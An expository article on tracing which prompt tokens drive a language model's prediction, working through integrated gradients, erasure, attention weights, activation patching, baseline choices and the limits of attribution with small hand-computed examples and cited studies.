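# Tracing which context tokens drive a prediction: integrated gradients, activation patching and their limits

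## Context positions, query tokens and the questions attribution can answer

Input attribution measures how much each part of a neural network's input contributed to a chosen output. For a language model, the input is a prompt split into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and the output is usually a prediction of the next token. An attribution map lists one score per input token. Researchers use these maps to check, for instance, whether an answer came from a document in the prompt or from what the model learned in training. The maps don't show how information travelled from a token to the answer. Researchers study that with a second family of methods, which change the network's internal state while it runs.

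Suppose a prompt contains two records and a question: "river: M, stone: K. river: ?" The question mark stands for the blank the model has to fill, and the correct answer is M. If every word, letter and punctuation mark is one token (real tokenizers vary), the model receives ten tokens.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | river | : | M | , | stone | : | K | . | river | : |
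| Part of the prompt | context | context | context | context | context | context | context | context | query | query, readout |

Positions 1 to 8 are the context positions. The query tokens, at positions 9 and 10, form the question. The model makes its prediction at position 10, the readout position.

### From "river:" to M

The standard language model is a decoder-only transformer, a stack of layers that processes all ten positions in parallel. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which may be thousands of numbers long. Each layer then computes an update from the vector at a position and adds it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers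 added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at position 10 into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, one can split the logit for M into a share for each component that wrote to position 10. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the algebra, which requires treating the rescaling before the final matrix as a constant.

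In a transformer layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately, and only attention moves information from one position to another. Without attention, the prediction at position 10 would be based only on the colon there, so the model would make the same prediction for every ten-token prompt that ends in a colon. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) reports that hybrid models have recently challenged the pure transformer as the default. These models also contain recurrent layers, which carry information along the sequence too.

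An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The query at position t and the key at position i give a score,

s(t, i) = q(t) · k(i) / √d,

where d is the length of these short vectors. The head computes scores only for i ≤ t. This restriction, the causal mask, stops any position from reading later ones. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

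a(t, i) = exp(s(t, i)) / Σ exp(s(t, j)), with the sum running over all j ≤ t.

Finally, the head sums the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position t. Suppose that at position 10 a head gives M a score of 4, K a score of 2, and the other eight positions a score of 0. The weights are then 0.78 for M, 0.11 for K, and about 0.014 for each of the others, so most of what the head writes into position 10 comes from M at position 3.

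The letter M doesn't resemble a river, so an earlier layer must have added the connection that gives M a high score. This could happen in three steps. A head at position 3 reads position 1 and adds information about the word "river" to M's vector. Another head copies "river" from position 9 to position 10. In a later layer, the query vector at position 10 matches the key at position 3, and the value carries the letter to position 10. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) contains evidence for such a division of labour, from a model with separate weights for storing context and predicting. Heads on the storing side wrote each position's previous token into it, heads on the predicting side did the matching, and disabling the previous-token heads hurt retrieval in particular. An ordinary transformer doesn't separate its weights this way, so its heads may not divide the work as cleanly.

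Because of the causal mask, the vectors at positions 1 to 8 would have been exactly the same in every layer if the prompt had ended in "stone:" instead. The model computes them without using the question, so everything that depends on the question happens at positions 9 and 10.

The word "query" has two unrelated uses here. Query tokens are part of the prompt's text, in this case "river" and the final colon, while query vectors are computed by every attention head at every position. Qwen3-8B, an open model used in several experiments below, has 36 layers of 32 heads, so this 10-token prompt would produce 11,520 query vectors, most of them at context positions. Query tokens also have keys and values, like any other token. In the route above, position 10 receives information about the question's subject through the value at position 9.

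### Three questions about one token

Someone who asks whether the answer depended on token 3 may want to know how sensitive the output is to a small change there. The gradient measures this by listing the rate at which the output changes as each number in the input changes slightly. Software can compute it for all ten embeddings in one backward pass through the network, and researchers usually condense it to one score per token. The small change doesn't correspond to a real substitution, since no other letter has an embedding that close to M's, and a rate measured at one point can mislead about inputs further away. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of which parts of a prompt a model's output uses, gives a two-token example. Let one token have a logit of 20u and the other a logit of 0, where u is the input. At u = 1 the log-probability of the first token has a gradient of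 about 0.00000004, yet at u = −1 the model outputs the second token. The gradient at u = 1 is nearly zero because the model is already certain, even though the input fully determines the output. *Sightline* also found that Qwen3-8B is often nearly certain, leaving less than 1% of the probability to all other tokens combined for one in five outputs. The logit itself still has a gradient of 20 at u = 1, which is a reason to differentiate logits rather than probabilities. Integrated gradients addresses the same problem by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

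A different question is how the output would change if position 3 held something else. Erasure tests this by removing or masking part of the input, and a milder variant substitutes another token. If P replaces M, a model that does the lookup properly should answer P, whereas replacing K with P should leave the answer unchanged. Changing the first "river" to "cloud" also spoils the answer, so "river" and M may both receive high scores, although "river" marks where the answer is and M is the answer itself. The choice of substitute matters too, because a prompt with a gap ("river: , stone: K.") is unlike most text the model has seen, and the output may change as much because the prompt is odd as because the letter is missing.

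Erasure, too, can miss relevant tokens when the prompt repeats information. If "river: M" occurs twice, removing either copy leaves the answer unchanged, so both copies score zero. On prompts with duplicated content, Xu and colleagues found that removing one input at a time barely distinguished the inputs a model had used from those it had ignored, scoring between 54 and 69 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

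Gradients and erasures at the input don't show how the letter got from position 3 to position 10, or what the model did with it on the way. To find out, a researcher has to intervene inside the network. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run of the model and measures how the output changes. For example, a researcher can use a second run on "river: P" to test at which position and layer the letter still affects the output. A related intervention cuts a single connection and leaves everything else in place.

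He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, cut connections of this kind in Qwen3-8B. Their prompts were similar to the river example, with a sentence that contains a name, then a question whose answer is that name. They used 100 names in five templates. In one experiment they stopped the other context tokens from attending to the name, while the final position could still read it directly. Almost half the time, the model named the right person in different words, such as "George" for Orwell. In two of the templates it often failed altogether, once answering "Mouse" when the list in the prompt contained Nobel. In those two templates, the final position's attention to the name had fallen sharply in the late layers. When they restored it to its former strength, almost all answers again referred to the right person.

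To test whether the other tokens had kept a copy of the name, He and colleagues made the reverse cut, letting the final position read everything except the name. Nearly all answers were then wrong, so the surrounding tokens had mostly been steering attention towards the name without storing it. Deleting them from the prompt might have shown that they matter, but it could not have separated steering from storing. The method is somewhat artificial, since zeroing a weight after the softmax leaves the others adding up to less than one, which never happens in normal operation. The result also comes from one model on very simple questions.

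### Why attention weights are not enough

Information moves between positions only through attention. Xu and colleagues proved that in a pure transformer, a small change at one position can affect a later one only along some chain of attention weights, so if every chain is zero, the change has no effect. But a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, so weights of 0.78 for M and 0.11 for K don't establish that M affects the prediction more.

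An attention weight multiplies a token's transformed vector, so the token's contribution depends on both. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) accounted for this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* by including the vector's length in the measurement. If a head's value and output matrices send a token's vector to zero, the token contributes nothing through that head, even with a weight close to one. A second head can also cancel the first by writing the exact opposite. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) define a token's contribution to an attention layer's output as the product of its weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in these contributions. Without the first token of the text, the weight explained 44.9%, and weight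 and angle together explained 83.4%. These figures describe what a token adds to a layer's output, which can differ from what it adds to the final answer.

Attention to the first token is misleading because many heads attend to it heavily whatever it is, a pattern called the attention sink. In the river prompt, the first token happens to be "river", which the question repeats. A heavy weight from position 10 to position 1 would look like a successful match, but it might also be there if the prompt had begun with "cloud". Many models put a special start marker in front of the text, which then becomes the sink. The sink also affects the model's predictions, which got worse when Cunningham and Cirone shrank the sink's value vector, apparently because that vector normally cancels the small contributions that accumulate from weakly attended tokens.

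In theory, a token with a small attention weight can also matter to the output. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives a token a weight of about two billionths, although changing that token would flip the output. The token's content also sets its key, so the change would raise its weight to nearly one. They did not find this in practice. In all 11,746 cases in their data where Qwen3-8B used an input, at least 11 of the model's 1,152 heads gave that input a weight of 0.01 or more.

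Attention weights also become harder to trace to individual tokens with depth. A weight in layer 20 connects two positions, but by then the vector at each position contains information from other tokens too. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in BERT, an early 12-layer transformer. For each vector, they computed gradients with respect to all the input tokens and took each token's share of the total. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of tokens were not the largest contributor to the vector at their own position. BERT has no causal mask, so it mixes in both directions, and the shares are themselves gradient scores, with the weaknesses of gradients. But GPT-2 Medium, a decoder-only model, shows the same tendency. According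 to *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), the part of its residual stream that comes from the token's own embedding keeps a length of about 3.1, while the part that comes from context grows from 6.3 in an early layer to 9.7 in the last.

So a late head that attends to the full stop at position 8 may be retrieving the letter M, if an earlier head wrote it there, and one that attends to position 3 may be retrieving the trace of "river". The amount of this indirect information flow depends on the model and the task. Xu and colleagues estimate that in Qwen3-8B, the direct route from an input to the positions that produce the output carries a median of 71% of the effect of removing the input. Attention rollout is a technique for tracing the indirect routes by multiplying the attention weights through the layers, but it treats each position as a simple blend of the ones it attended to and again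 ignores the values.

The original words can still be recovered after mixing. Brunner and colleagues recovered 93% of the input tokens from BERT's last layer with a simple linear map. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, two different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last position. In principle, then, the vector at position 10 identifies the whole prompt, including K and "stone", even when the model answers M and would have answered M with any other letter in place of K.

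## Integrated gradients on a lookup small enough to work by hand

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients (IG) to deal with near-zero gradients like the one in the earlier two-token example. They illustrated the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. IG averages the gradient from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1.

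For a function F with many inputs, a real input x and a baseline x′, the score of input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, all inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to their real values. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, with the sum running over k = 1, …, m.

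Each step needs one forward and one backward pass. The exact scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output on the real input minus the output on the baseline. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It requires F to be continuous, so it can fail in models that route each token to one of several expert sub-networks, because the output may jump when the routing changes.

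The inputs of a language model, for this purpose, are the numbers in its embeddings. A token with a 4,000-dimensional embedding receives 4,000 scores, which researchers usually add up:

score(t) = Σ_j IG_{t,j} = (e_t − b_t) · g_t,

where e_t is the token's embedding, b_t its baseline embedding and g_t the average gradient along the path. If one dimension contributes +3 and another −2, the token scores 1. Adding the scores preserves completeness, whereas adding their absolute values doesn't. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), for example, researchers asked Phi-3 models whether a prompt was an evaluation or a real deployment. They applied IG to the logit difference between the two answers, with an all-zero baseline and 50 steps, and summed over the embedding dimensions. They also zeroed the gradients for their own instructions, so the remaining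 scores covered only part of the change in the logit difference.

### One head and two tokens

We can reduce the river lookup to a single attention head that reads two tokens: A, which holds the answer, and C, which is filler. A has a match score of 8 and a value of 10, and C has 0 for both. (Real values are vectors, but one number is enough here.) The softmax gives A a weight of e⁸/(e⁸ + 1) = 0.99966, so the head outputs 0.99966 × 10 = 9.997.

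The gradient of the output with respect to A's match score is 10 × 0.99966 × 0.00034, or about 0.0034. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to get an attribution, attributes 0.0034 × 8 = 0.027 of the output to the score. But if the score falls to 0, A matches no better than C, each token gets half the weight, and the output drops by 5.00, nearly 190 times the attribution.

This is saturation, meaning A's weight is so close to its maximum of 1 that small changes in the score hardly affect it. Lowering the score from 8 to 4 would only reduce the output to 9.82. Most of the change in output happens at scores below 4, and a gradient taken at 8 gives no information about that range. Saturation can also make attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of internal interventions, inaccurate.

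IG recovers the 5.00 when the baseline score is 0 and A's value is held at 10. The approximation needs a fair number of steps because the sum above uses the gradient at the far end of each step and so misses some of the steep part near the baseline. It gives 3.75 with 8 steps, 4.50 with 20, 4.80 with 50 and 4.96 with 300. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step would give 4.996 with 8 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and to add steps if the two differ.

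The gradient of 0.0034 is correct for small changes in the score. The attribution of 0.027 multiplies that gradient by 8, but the gradient doesn't stay constant over a change that large. The 5.00 is how much the output falls when A is made to match as poorly as the filler, and it depends on the number of fillers. With 99 fillers instead of one, the same change would lower the output from 9.68 to 0.10.

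Another baseline sets A's value to 0 and keeps its match. The head still gives A almost all its weight but has nothing to copy, so the output falls by 9.997. A third baseline replaces A with a typical token. If tokens in A's place usually match as well as A does and carry a value of 4, A accounts for 6.00. A's attribution is therefore 5.00, 6.00 or 9.997, depending on the baseline. The 5.00 measures the effect of A's match, the 6.00 measures the difference between A and a typical token in its place, and the 9.997 measures the effect of A's value. None of these is the correct importance of A, because "without A" can mean without its match, without its value, or with a typical token in its place.

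C scores zero in all these cases because it equals its baseline, which makes the factor x_i − x′_i zero. Yet raising C's match score to 8 would halve the output. *LIG* (2026), a method for tracing contributions within a transformer layer, has the same problem when it uses a token's own vector as the baseline, since the token's contribution to itself is then zero by construction. The method replaces that zero with a rescaled score from an all-zero baseline.

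### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG with axioms because they didn't trust the available tests. One such test deletes the highest-scoring pixels of an image, which has the same weakness as leaving a gap in a prompt. They required the following:

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this in the ReLU example.
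- Sensitivity (b): a feature on which the function doesn't depend gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Completeness, as defined above.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

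Implementation invariance also limits what IG can show about a mechanism. Two networks that compute the same function in entirely different ways will have identical attribution maps at the input.

The axioms don't yet determine the path. An earlier theorem from economics, about dividing the cost of a project among its users, shows that implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness leave only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from the baseline to the input. The route matters. Suppose that A's score and value both start at 0, so that the output rises from 0 to 9.997. The credit can be divided in several ways:

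| Route from the baseline to A's real score and value | Credit to the match score | Credit to the value |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the score first, then the value | 0 | 9.997 |
| Raise the value first, then the score | 4.997 | 5.000 |
| Average of these two orders | 2.498 | 7.498 |
| Raise both together in a straight line (IG) | 0.863 | 9.134 |

Each row adds up to 9.997, apart from rounding, so every route gives A the same total. The routes differ only in how they split that total between A's match and its content.

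Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. Averages over several paths can preserve it too. The best known is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages over every order in which the features could change. The third row shows this average for two features. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to x₁ and the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues said that preferring one of these results to the other is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to the Shapley value was the amount of computation it takes, since n features have n! orders.

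*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that several sets of axioms lead to IG, but that each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about tracing influence between a network's layers, adds a fifth requirement to rule out the averages as well: if the coordinate system is rotated so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis should get all the credit. This makes sense for hidden layers, whose coordinates are arbitrary, but is less convincing for a prompt, which comes divided into tokens.

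### Two copies of the answer

If we add a second copy of A with the same score and value, as when "river: M" occurs twice in the prompt, each copy gets half the weight and the output is 9.998. Blanking one copy, by setting its score and value to 0, lowers the output by about 0.005, and blanking both lowers it by 9.998. With both copies blank as the baseline, IG gives each copy 4.999. We can find this without integrating, since the two attributions must be equal by symmetry and add up to 9.998 by completeness.

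The 0.005 correctly predicts the effect of removing one copy. It doesn't show that the copy is irrelevant, because the same reasoning would make the other copy irrelevant too, and then nothing in the prompt would explain the answer. The 4.999 is an equal share of the joint effect, and it overstates the effect of removing one copy by a factor of about a thousand. The 9.998 is the effect of removing both copies, and it doesn't show whether one would have been enough.

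Redundancy differs from saturation because it remains a problem even when one measures the full effect of a change rather than just a gradient. It also occurs inside networks, where backup heads can compensate for heads that a researcher has disabled.

### Baselines for real prompts

In a real model, a token's score and value both come from its embedding, so a researcher can't set them to zero separately by changing the input. The researcher chooses a baseline embedding, and the network computes the score and value from it.

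Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero represents the extreme of unimportance, though they acknowledged that it doesn't correspond to any valid input. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which compares gradient-based attributions for large language models, found that IG with the zero baseline gave early tokens disproportionately high scores and obscured "Columbia", the word on which the prediction depended. The gradients were large near the baseline, where the inputs are unlike anything in training, and this part of the path dominated the sum. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, found IG more reliable than the other gradient methods it tried, including plain gradients and averages over noisy copies of the input. Neither result settles the matter,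 since attributions that are good enough for steering could still overrate early tokens.

Padding tokens, which fill up short texts so that several can run together, are an obvious but questionable alternative. Models normally train with padding hidden from attention, so they aren't trained to treat it as empty. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) reports that even small amounts of visible padding shifted models' activations, and that smaller and older models generated worse text.

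Some models have a mask token, which stands for a hidden word that the model learns to fill in. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) argued for using it as the baseline in BERT and similar models, because the mask replaces many different words in training, while the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a meaningful word. In Enguehard's tests on film reviews, IG improved greatly with the mask baseline.

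IG can also use many baselines instead of one. In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) aims to explain why a model made a particular prediction rather than a neutral one, such as the overall class frequencies. In a nonlinear model, the average input doesn't generally produce a neutral prediction, so Hentschel runs IG from many real inputs, gives more weight to those whose predictions are close to neutral, and averages the results. The scores then add up to the real output minus the neutral one. Other averages may have the same total but divide it differently among the features. Hentschel tested the method on a synthetic regression, house prices and images of digits. Prompts are harder because they differ in length, and the same position can hold a name in one and a comma in another.

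### Paths between words

Even with a good baseline, the straight line to a token passes through embeddings that don't belong to any token. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) proposed a bent path that stays near real words. From the current word, the algorithm picks a neighbour in the embedding space, adjusts it so that every dimension keeps moving towards the baseline, and repeats. In DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, this reduced the average distance to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229 on one set of film reviews. Removing the top-scoring fifth of the words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.310, compared with 0.248 for ordinary IG. Across three models and three datasets, the new method did better in eight of nine combinations. A variant, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), places evenly spaced points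 on the straight line and moves each to a nearby word.

Sanyal and Ren used padding as the baseline. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token, ordinary IG beat the discretized version in all nine combinations on two of the three measures, including the drop in probability. The choice of baseline mattered more than whether the path passed near real words.

Enguehard instead objected that IG moves every word at once, so the intermediate points are sentences of partly interpolated embeddings whose meaning may have little to do with the original. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word from the mask to its real embedding while the others stay fixed, then does the same for the next word. It did better than IG in most of the tests, even with 10 steps per word against 250 steps for IG, settings that took about the same time on 25-word sentences.

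By completeness, however, the scores for one word's dimensions add up to the output on the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. Two runs of the model would give the same number without any gradients. Summed to one score per word, the method is therefore single-word erasure, apart from approximation error and a final rescaling. With two copies of A and the blank as the mask, each copy would score 0.005. The scores also no longer add up to the total change. For BERT on one set of reviews, the gap was 4.82, compared with 0.30 for IG. The tests also masked words and measured the change in the output, which is close to what the method itself computes.

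Saturation can also occur along the path. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) examined where on the path the scores of image classifiers came from. In Inception-v3, the output made 90% of its change in the first 28% of the path on average. Yet the scores from the remaining 72% were about two and a half times as large as those from the first 28%, measured by the length of the score vector. With thousands of pixels, large positive and negative gradients can cancel in the sum while still distorting the individual scores. The head with one changing score can't show this effect, because its gradient is zero wherever its output is flat. When Miglani and colleagues kept only the first part of the path, the rankings of pixels agreed better with the effects of deleting them. They recommend plotting the output along the path before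 trusting the scores.

### A trained state of absence

Diffusion language models may offer a better baseline. A masked diffusion model is trained to fill in a text where [MASK] tokens replace a random share of the tokens, from none to all, rather than to predict the next token.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that this gives IG a meaningful baseline. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a diffusion model designed so that users can trace its outputs. They say the model has learned to treat [MASK] as "no information at this position" because it has had to predict tokens with masks in every position. Autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, have no such trained state, and zero embeddings and padding are both unfamiliar inputs to them. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation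 Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach in which the baseline is a layer's activations with the whole prompt masked and the text generated so far left in place.

The argument is strong for the two ends of the path. BERT's mask token is trained too, but unlike a diffusion model, BERT never learned to work with almost everything masked. The problem of in-between embeddings remains, because each position in training held either a mask or a real token, never a mixture of the two. Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as states the model was trained on, but their own account of the training doesn't support this.

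A mask isn't necessarily neutral either. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added 50 mask tokens to the input of several diffusion models and measured the gradient of the prediction with respect to every token. The extra masks had markedly larger gradients than the ordinary words. The distraction did not show up in the Dream models' performance, so the gradients may overstate it. Still, the masks in a masked prompt may themselves affect the output, and IG would attribute the removal of that effect to the real words. Autoregressive models could also be given a trained baseline by adding masking during fine-tuning, as in earlier work cited by Madsen and colleagues.

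### A limit on what the scores can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limitation that no choice of baseline removes. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Linear here means that in a model without interactions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own part of the function.

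Imagine a user who wants to know how a model behaves when feature j changes by at most δ from its current value. There are two possibilities, g⁰ and g¹. For instance, the output may rise with the feature under g⁰ and fall under g¹. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose. Let specificity be the probability of choosing correctly in the worst case among all models that behave like g⁰, and sensitivity the same for g¹. For any rule the user might follow, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

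specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and so already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires at least part of the baseline to lie outside the small range that the user asks about. The set of possible models must also include models that follow g⁰ or g¹ inside the range and continue outside it in two linear pieces. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and for them these methods identify the behaviour correctly.

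The attention head illustrates the proof. If only A's match score varies, completeness requires its attribution to equal the output at a score of 8 minus the output at the baseline of 0. Between scores of 7 and 9, the output rises only from 9.991 to 9.999. Another model could be identical in that range but already output 9.997 at a score of 0, and its attribution would then be 0 instead of 5.00. Changing the function outside the range can therefore produce any attribution without changing the behaviour inside it. A third model could start at 5.00, climb to 12 and be falling as it passes 9.997 at a score of 8. Its attribution would again be 5.00, even though a slightly higher score would lower the output.

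A worst case over all possible models may not be representative of the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered the simple functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of these functions. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could be used to tell if increasing a feature raises the output, and if the output responds to the feature at all. IG and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

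These experiments did not include language models, and the proof concerns continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete ones with more than a few values. The result fits the river prompt, where a high IG score for M, measured from a mask, doesn't establish what the model would answer if P replaced M. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. This always works in principle but can take many runs. In one of their examples with 10 features, a reliable answer took about 20,000.

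### Whether scores should add up

Bilodeau and colleagues see completeness as part of the problem, since it constrains the sum of the scores, which has little to do with what happens when one feature changes. They also cite a proof by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret that completeness conflicts with a form of stability. One might want the scores in a region where a model is exactly linear to depend only on its slopes there, but no complete method can guarantee this.

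On the other side, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends completeness because it gives meaning to a score's size and sign. With completeness, a score of 2 means two units of the change in the output. The same disagreement appears in the comments under Apollo Research's post. One reader thought completeness was unnecessary and that no sensible method could provide it, and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. Someone replied, without much confidence, that scores without any such bound hardly count as attributions.

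In the attention head with two copies of A, the effects of blanking each copy separately add up to 0.010, while blanking both has an effect of 9.998. With one copy, setting the score to 0 lowers the output by 5.00 and setting the value to 0 lowers it by 9.997. These effects add up to 15.0, although the original output was only 9.997. The sum of individual effects is too small when inputs can replace each other and too large when they depend on each other. Attributions that satisfy completeness add up to the correct total, but they are no longer the effects of individual changes.

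Which of these is worse depends on the use. Someone who wants to know what share of a logit difference came from a document and what share from the instructions needs scores that add up, and can sum them over whole sentences. Someone who wants to know whether the answer would stay the same without a sentence can find out by removing it and running the model again. Reporting the effect of removing every combination of tokens would avoid having to divide credit among them. That takes three extra runs for two copies of A, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

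## Finding the one example that settles an ambiguous rule

The river prompt contains the answer, but many other prompts require the model to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new input. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from the context without any change to its weights. An attribution map for such a prompt should show which examples established the rule.

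Consider a prompt with three examples and a question:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| aa | aaaa |
| hh | hhhh |
| vvv | vvvvv |
| i | ? |

The first two examples fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters". The third fits only "add two letters", because doubling would give six v's. The answer is therefore iii, whereas doubling would give ii. Of the three examples, only the third would leave the rule ambiguous if it were removed.

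Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process Elicited in In-Context Learning?*, turned prompts of this kind into a test of attribution methods. Each prompt has exactly one decisive example, at a random position, and a method succeeds if it gives that example the highest score. With ten examples, guessing succeeds 10% of the time. They used five tasks with competing rules:

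| Task | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | Add a fixed number of tokens | Multiply the number of tokens |
| Linear or distinct | Give the letter at a fixed position | Give the letter that differs from the rest |
| Verb or object | True if the verb is "like" | True if the object is a city |
| Tense or article | True if the verb ends in -ing | True if the sentence starts with "The" |
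| Adjective or title case | True if there is an adjective | True if the sentence is in title case |

A sixth task, associative recall, has no competing rules. Its examples pair words with digits, and the question repeats one of the words, so the task is the river lookup with more records.

Each task had 200 questions, and in the rule tasks each rule was right for half of them. Prompts had 10, 50 or 100 examples. The models were Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion and, in an appendix, Mistral-7B. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the tasks to make sure they could solve them. Gemma-2-2B then answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly, but without the examples it did no better than guessing. The attribution test included only questions the model had answered correctly. Before fine-tuning, the models gave similar patterns, with lower attribution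 scores on three of the tasks.

In this test, erasure blocks all attention to a whole example in every layer and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient over a token's embedding dimensions. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding first, and IG uses the all-zero baseline. For these three methods, an example's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Ye and colleagues also tried attention weights, the similarity between each example and the question together with its answer, and the model's own explanation. To get the explanation, they numbered the examples, gave the model the right answer and asked which example had been most helpful.

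### Comparing the answer with a foil

All the examples in the letter prompt help the model to see that the answer consists of i's. Only the decisive one favours iii over ii. A score for the probability of iii mixes the two effects. Contrastive attribution, which Ye and colleagues took from earlier work by Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig, separates them by subtracting the score for a chosen wrong answer, the foil:

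contrastive score = score for the right answer − score for the foil.

Suppose the model gives iii a probability of 0.80 and ii a probability of 0.10. Removing an ambiguous example leaves the format less clear, so both probabilities fall, to 0.70 and 0.05. Removing the decisive example changes them to 0.70 and 0.20. Without a foil, each example's score is the drop in the probability of iii, which is 0.10 for both. With ii as the foil, we subtract the drop in the probability of ii, so the ambiguous example scores 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 and the decisive one scores 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20.

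The same comparison can help to diagnose mistakes. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares a wrong token with the correct token that the model ranked below it. In most cases from benchmarks of instruction following, agent tasks and programming, the attribution map at the input was enough to show what had gone wrong. One common pattern was a low score for a token that should have mattered. Arithmetic errors were harder to diagnose. For example, after writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, Qwen3-0.6B ranked 0 above 1 as the next digit, though the true value is 1.415. A model can't copy that digit from the prompt, so a map of the prompt does little to explain the error.

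### Which methods found the decisive example

Erasure gave the best results in most comparisons. Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm was usually the most accurate on the five rule tasks, while IG was the least accurate on all six tasks. Multiplying by the embedding did not generally help either. Ye and colleagues suggest that the length of an embedding mostly reflects general properties of a word, such as its frequency, which are irrelevant to these artificial tasks. Erasure needs a separate run for every example, so it takes a lot of compute on long prompts.

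In the Gemma-2 family, gradient methods became less accurate as the models grew, while the models' own explanations improved. But when the number of examples in the prompt rose from 10 to 100 in Gemma-2-2B, the gradient methods stayed as accurate or improved, even though the chance of guessing right fell from 10% to 1%, and the model's own explanations became much worse. IG required too much computation to include in these comparisons, so the gradient trends come from the two simpler methods.

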